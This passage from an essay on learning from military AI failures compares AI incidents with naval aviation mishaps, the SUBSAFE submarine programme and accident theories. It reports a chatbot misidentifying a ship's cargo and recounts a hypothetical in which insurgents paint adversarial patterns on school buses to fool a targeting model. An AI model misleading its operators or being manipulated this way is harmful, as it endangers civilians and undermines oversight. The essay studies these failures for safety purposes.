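| YFQ-42A crash, 2026 | The autopilot's weight calculation | No public sign of one | Software testing | Investigators |
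| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot's identification of cargo | Probably | The analyst's own check | Officials, just before the boarding |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A drone's approach to its target | Unknown | A pilot, whom Russia had removed | Ukrainian investigators |

A model error is certain only in the two tests, where the testers knew what was in front of the sensor and therefore what the software should have reported. Nobody had a known correct output to compare against in Gaza and Zaporizhzhia, so the lack of confirmed model errors there doesn't show that such errors are rare in the field.

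The cases are also a skewed sample. The public heard about most of them because people died, an operation nearly went badly wrong, or an official chose to talk. A model that mislabels a few lorries every day for a year may never come to public attention.

People who caught a mistake before it did harm usually did so by looking at something other than the software's output. Officials went back to the intelligence about the ship. The analyst who noticed changes at Minab had looked at the site rather than its database entry.

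### Aviation accidents

Military flying was once very dangerous even outside combat. According to Naval Safety Command, the US Navy's safety organisation, naval aviation had 13,201 serious non-combat accidents in 1945, which destroyed 6,497 aircraft and killed 3,171 pilots and aircrew.

The US military services classify an accident as a Class A mishap, the most serious category, if it kills or permanently disables someone or causes damage above a set amount. *New Flight Safety Record* (Mehuron) traces the decline in these mishaps from 1975 to 1997, and *Navy safety boss grapples with '14 spike in aviation mishaps* (Navy Times, 2015) reports that fiscal 2013 was the Navy's safest year.

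| Year | Aircraft | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Naval aviation | 83.3 |
| 1953 | Naval aviation | 51.2 |
| 1975 | Navy and Marine Corps | 7.3 |
| 1997 | Navy and Marine Corps | 1.9 |
| Fiscal 2013 | Navy, crewed aircraft only | 0.48 |

The definition has changed (the damage threshold was $2 million in 2014 and is now $2.5 million), so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the fall is far too large for the change to explain.

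Better aircraft and crash investigations each account for some of the improvement. After a serious crash, the American services normally hold two inquiries. A safety board, usually led by someone from outside the unit, tries only to prevent a repeat. It secures the wreckage, reads the flight recorder, collects maintenance and training records, tests failed parts and interviews the crew. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use what those witnesses say to punish anyone. The board's report gives causes and recommendations, and a safety centre keeps it on file. A separate legal inquiry gathers evidence for discipline, compensation and the public.

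Squadrons then have to apply what the boards find. The Naval School of Aviation Safety trains more than 750 officers a year, so commanders usually have someone nearby who knows how to investigate. *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011) notes that the Navy more than halved its major accident rate between 1958 and 1963, while flying some of the most challenging new aircraft in its history. In those years the Navy began training pilots on each type of aircraft in special squadrons before they joined the fleet, and introduced standard written procedures for each type.

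Even in this mature programme, small numbers are hard to interpret. The Navy had four Class A mishaps in fiscal 2013 and 14 in fiscal 2014. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. But 2013 was a record low, and the year after a record low is usually worse. The head of the Naval Safety Center declined to call one year a trend.

Military aviation mishaps have risen recently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* counts 54 Class A aviation mishaps across the US military in 2024, the most since 2018. Washington Examiner's *Elizabeth Warren demands answers after uptick in lethal military aircraft crashes* reports that the Marine Corps rate rose from 1.33 to 3.91 and the Army's from 0.76 to 2.02. The Navy's own count rose from eight in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according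 to PBS's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). Eighty years of experience reduced accidents, but the services have to keep working to hold the rate down.

### Submarines after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, the first of a new class of American attack submarines, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan later told Congress that the Navy never learned the exact cause but had a likely explanation (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. Shipyard workers had tested 145 of them with ultrasound and found 14% below standard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. One or more probably gave way. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice probably blocked the pipes carrying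 the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the boat up.

Within two months the Navy had created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. Its only purposes are to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. Engineers draw a boundary around every part needed for either purpose, and strict rules apply to everything inside it.

The contract for a new boat states those rules. Workers who fit a valve or test a pipe record what they did and sign for it, and an independent reviewer checks the record. The Navy won't certify a submarine without these records, however good the work was, and keeps them for the life of the boat. NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), from the command that runs the programme, says the records can trace a metal back to its quarry. Auditors inspect a sample of the equipment and records. The programme manager,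 the engineering authority and the safety office must all agree before the boat goes on sea trials. They review the evidence again before it may operate without restrictions.

Certification can also lapse. Anyone who later opens a part of the submarine inside the boundary must get authorisation, document the repair and restore the part to its certified condition. Once a year, staff hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it was made.

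Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by 2023. It lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The difference is too large to be luck, though better boats and navigation may explain part of it.

SUBSAFE's success led to complacency. After a series of incidents in the mid-1980s, the Navy reviewed the programme and found that staff had begun to treat its standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had already made the safety office an independent organisation to strengthen its checks on everyone else.

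### Practice, causes and versions

Engineers learn about a jet engine on every training flight because it burns fuel the same way in peace and war. A recognition model learns less from peacetime, and so do the people who depend on it, because exercises involve mostly friendly vehicles on familiar terrain while the enemy keeps its newest launchers hidden. Office chatbots are an exception, since hundreds of thousands of people use them for paperwork that changes little in wartime. A military could learn a great deal about their errors by checking a sample of the answers.

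Software that flies aircraft also needs many hours of flight before anyone can show that it is safe. In 1997 the American services together had about 1.5 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that new software causes fewer than that, a fleet would have to fly 200,000 hours without a Class A mishap. A hundred aircraft flying 300 hours a year each would need almost seven years, and nobody could change the software during that time. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report supported by defence and AI companies, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to expect poor or no communications in most future operations. Developers may therefore never receive much of the data on how its software performs in those operations.

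Militaries don't always need to know the exact cause of a failure to prevent another. The Navy built SUBSAFE without knowing exactly what sank the Thresher, by correcting every plausible cause at once. But this worked because workers could test joints one at a time and replace the bad ones without weakening the good ones. Testers can find that a model mislabels 14% of a certain kind of image, but they can't find the parameters responsible and replace them.

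SUBSAFE's limited scope is easier to copy. The program doesn't try to guarantee that a submarine will succeed in its mission, and the flight limits on the AI-flown F-16 had a similarly modest purpose. In targeting, this approach can be applied only to parts of the problem, such as setting areas where a weapon may never fire.

SUBSAFE also assumes that whatever it certifies stays the same until someone deliberately opens it up. The programme's rules changed 37 times in their first 11 years, about once every four months, but each boat kept its hull and most of its pipes. A military that replaced its model every 30 days would install about 134 versions in the same period.

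Software is easier to investigate than a pipe joint in one respect, because a military can keep an exact copy of an old model and run it again years later. But it needs the copy, the input and preferably the training data, which suppliers often hold. NAVSEA can trace metal to a quarry, but a military that rents a commercial language model usually can't find out which documents the supplier trained it on.

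Enemy adaptation is the biggest difference. Scharre points out that everyone involved in running a nuclear power station wants it to work safely. Water pressure at a given depth stays the same however the Navy reinforces a joint, but an enemy will respond to a fix by looking for the next weak point. SUBSAFE's record and the 1945 aviation figure both exclude combat, so neither measures how well these methods work against an opponent who is trying to cause the failure.

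### Near misses

Safety programmes depend on people reporting mistakes that did no harm. A speaker quoted by NAVSEA said these near misses matter because "you have to actually pick them apart and find the rest". In aviation, confidentiality helps people admit their mistakes.

Confidential reporting won't help as much with AI as it does in aviation. A pilot who nearly flies into a mountain usually knows it and needs only a reason to speak up. An analyst who passes on a chatbot's false statement believes it is true, so has nothing to report. To find these errors, a military has to check some outputs that nobody has complained about.

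It also has to combine the results. Suppose a recognition model mistakes one type of fire engine for a launcher, and 50 units each see the error once in a year. In each unit, an operator corrects the label and thinks little of it. Only someone with all 50 reports would recognise that the model has a fault.

Secrecy makes this harder. A report that a certain camouflage net hides lorries from a model would be very useful to the enemy, so officials have good reason to classify it, but doing so may keep it from developers, allied forces and other units with the same model. CSET also warns that a government that discovers its AI has been compromised may doubt that its weapons will work, and that this doubt could push it towards escalation if war seems close.

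Protection has drawbacks in aviation too, because confidential safety reports are withheld from the public as well as from a pilot's commander. Congress recently passed an amendment by Senator Elizabeth Warren that requires the release of root causes and safety issues from accidents, and Warren has demanded summaries of three years of internal reports. An AI reporting system would need similar access for outsiders, or officials could use it to hide embarrassing cases.

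People who remember past failures have to be there when the next one occurs. Sullivan said that the Navy's engineering command, facing cuts and an ageing workforce, hired more than 1,000 engineers from 1998 but had a net gain of only 300. The older engineers had time to train the new ones, yet Sullivan still worried about having enough staff to oversee submarine work. The Pentagon's cuts to its testing office and civilian-harm team create the same risk for AI. The Pentagon could correct this problem, which has nothing to do with machine learning, by hiring and keeping staff.

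### Earlier warnings

Scharre made much of this argument in 2016, when, in Scharre's words, autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". Scharre reasoned that the damage a faulty weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone can correct it. A person who approves each shot keeps that time short. Without that person, the weapon might repeat its error until it ran out of ammunition.

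Scharre also doubted that organisations could estimate the risk. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger.

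In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, extended the argument from AI to other technologies, including synthetic biology. He expected the American national security establishment to lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions". Military superiority offers little protection against this, because deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. Danzig wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for enemies, design systems that recover well, and agree on reporting systems with its opponents, whose accidents could also harm Americans.

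Scharre considers a human operator the best fail-safe, while Danzig thinks keeping humans in the loop has little and declining benefit. The later cases partly support both views. People stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, but about three dozen people handled the Minab target without noticing the school. The people who prevented harm looked at the original evidence, which they had time to do.

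In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) group machine learning failures into three kinds: unfamiliar or corrupted inputs, badly specified goals, and systems that people can't adequately monitor or control. In one of their invented scenarios, insurgents steal the code of an American targeting system and use it to design patterns that the system will misread. They paint "enemy" patterns on school buses and "non-enemy" ones on their own vehicles, and hurried analysts order strikes on the buses. Arnold and Toner expect accidents to be more likely under competitive pressure, when systems act too fast for people to intervene, when users are untrained or distracted, and when many systems run the same model.

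They wanted the US government to make it easier to share information about AI accidents and near misses, and to consider a shared repository modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database. Companies that disclosed what went wrong might get protection for their commercial secrets in return.

### Keeping a record of AI failures

Five years later the Pentagon wasn't systematically collecting even the lessons from its AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four government departments and agencies, including Maven and three other Defense Department projects. None of the departments or agencies had a policy that required staff to record what they learned. Officials said they'd had to work out on their own how to buy AI. The Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendation that it change its policy.

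The report gives examples of lessons lost this way. Maven officials said the department had first funded the programme without clear requirements, to move quickly. They found that they couldn't hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries they needed, so they began writing performance measures into later contracts. No policy required them to pass this lesson on. Maven's staff also held a two-day meeting about rights to data and other intellectual property, and still wanted more training afterwards.

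A civilian example more closely resembles the failures in this field. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing storm and fire damage confused different types of dwelling. They expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but didn't document the problem, so colleagues elsewhere using the same contract might not have known about it.

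GAO studied purchasing, so its findings don't show whether the Pentagon or any other military keeps a shared record of AI failures in service. Such a record could well be classified, like the Pentagon's list of more than 200 AI-related activities.

Anyone setting up a record of incidents has to decide what to include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025. Aviation's Class A threshold, based on deaths and damage, would exclude the Chinese ship because nothing happened to it. A definition that required a model error would exclude Minab, and the record would lose the useful lesson that some staff expected Maven to perform a check it apparently did not. A definition broad enough to include both, such as any serious failure in a process that used AI, would soon cover a large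 share of what a modern headquarters does.

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory reports of certain incidents with voluntary reports. Aviation uses much the same system, which would also suit militaries. They could require a report whenever AI contributed to a death or a cancelled operation, and invite troops to report anything else that looked odd.

### Two theories of accidents

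Researchers have long disagreed about whether good organisations can prevent accidents in complicated systems. In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and in which one failure quickly leads to the next.

Perrow's best-known example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

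High reliability theory starts from organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. *Machine Failing* lists what researchers think these have in common: they defer to experienced operators, study their failures, and can move authority between senior leaders and people on the spot as the situation requires. (Jeffrey Ding's own explanation puts more weight on how militaries develop and buy software.)

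Normal accident theory fits the Navy's drone boats well. A rule that keeps a boat 80 metres from other objects is sensible, and so is towing a boat out of harbour, but combining them threw a captain into the water. Learned software adds this kind of complexity inside a single component, where nobody can diagram the interactions.

The theory fits Minab less well. A school building doesn't move, and nothing about the target required a decision within minutes. Commanders created the time pressure. High reliability theory is more useful here, because the people best qualified to look for civilians weren't asked to review the site. But its advice to defer to experienced operators is hard to follow with a model that arrived last month, since nobody has experience of how it fails.

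Both theories are hard to disprove, because any accident can count as the rare but inevitable one that Perrow expected, and an organisation counts as highly reliable until it has a disaster. They are more useful as practical advice. Normal accident theory is a reason to build in slack, such as the hours that let officials recheck the intelligence about the ship, and high reliability theory is a reason to give someone the knowledge and authority to use that slack.

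Scharre doubts that militaries could apply SUBSAFE's standards to autonomous weapons in general. The American submarine force is a small community with a single kind of product, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Even nuclear weapons don't always receive the necessary care. In 2007 a US Air Force bomber carried six of them between two bases without the crew's knowledge, and ground staff didn't discover them until the next day.

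### Objections

The objection that several of the cases were failures of data, staffing or policy is largely right. Something failed in nine of the ten cases, and four of those nine show no sign of a model error. One of the four, Patriot, involved no machine learning. People who cite Minab as an example of AI choosing the wrong building go beyond the evidence.

It weakens the argument about experience less, because the same safeguards have to catch both kinds of error. A reviewer who trusts a target's label will miss a wrong label from a model just as easily as one from an old database. Having someone examine the site itself works as a remedy for both. If anything, bad data is the easier problem, since a correct record exists somewhere or an analyst can create one.

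Another objection is that militaries have always relied on minds they can't read. The US Navy uses dolphins to find mines, and armies use dogs to smell explosives. Handlers can't inspect a dog's reasons any better than engineers can interpret a model's parameters, so they give the dog a narrow job, test it regularly and work with it for years. Some of the animals' failures also resemble those of machine learning systems. According to popular histories of the Second World War, the Soviet army used its own tanks to train dogs to carry explosives under tanks, and in battle some of the dogs ran back towards Soviet tanks.

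Military experience with animals is useful, especially the practice of approving an animal for one task and retesting it. But the same faulty model may be running in a thousand places, so it can endanger far more people than one confused dog. Handlers can see when a dog is tired or frightened, whereas a model may show no such signs, and its supplier may replace it overnight with a version that behaves slightly differently. Soldiers differ from models even more, because a commander can ask them what they saw, and they may refuse an order that makes no sense.

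The hardest objection to answer is that AI should be compared with people, who also make terrible mistakes. The crew of the USS Vincennes killed 290 people after misreading a correct display. Scharre accepts that people in war make fatal errors and deliberately commit atrocities. A model that errs less often than the people it replaces could save many lives, even if nobody can explain its errors.

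The choice is usually between people with the software and people without it, so it makes sense to measure both on the same cases, with the same time available. Scharre describes chess matches in which a person and a program together beat either alone. But with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person added nothing and could make the play worse, and Scharre expected people to need more time to contribute as computers improved. An analyst with 20 seconds for each target might add equally little, and a trial that allowed an hour for each wouldn't reveal this.

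The comparison should also include the errors that people prevent, which don't appear in lists of wrongly struck buildings. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters believed a Serbian radar was located. Twelve seconds before impact, the video became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.
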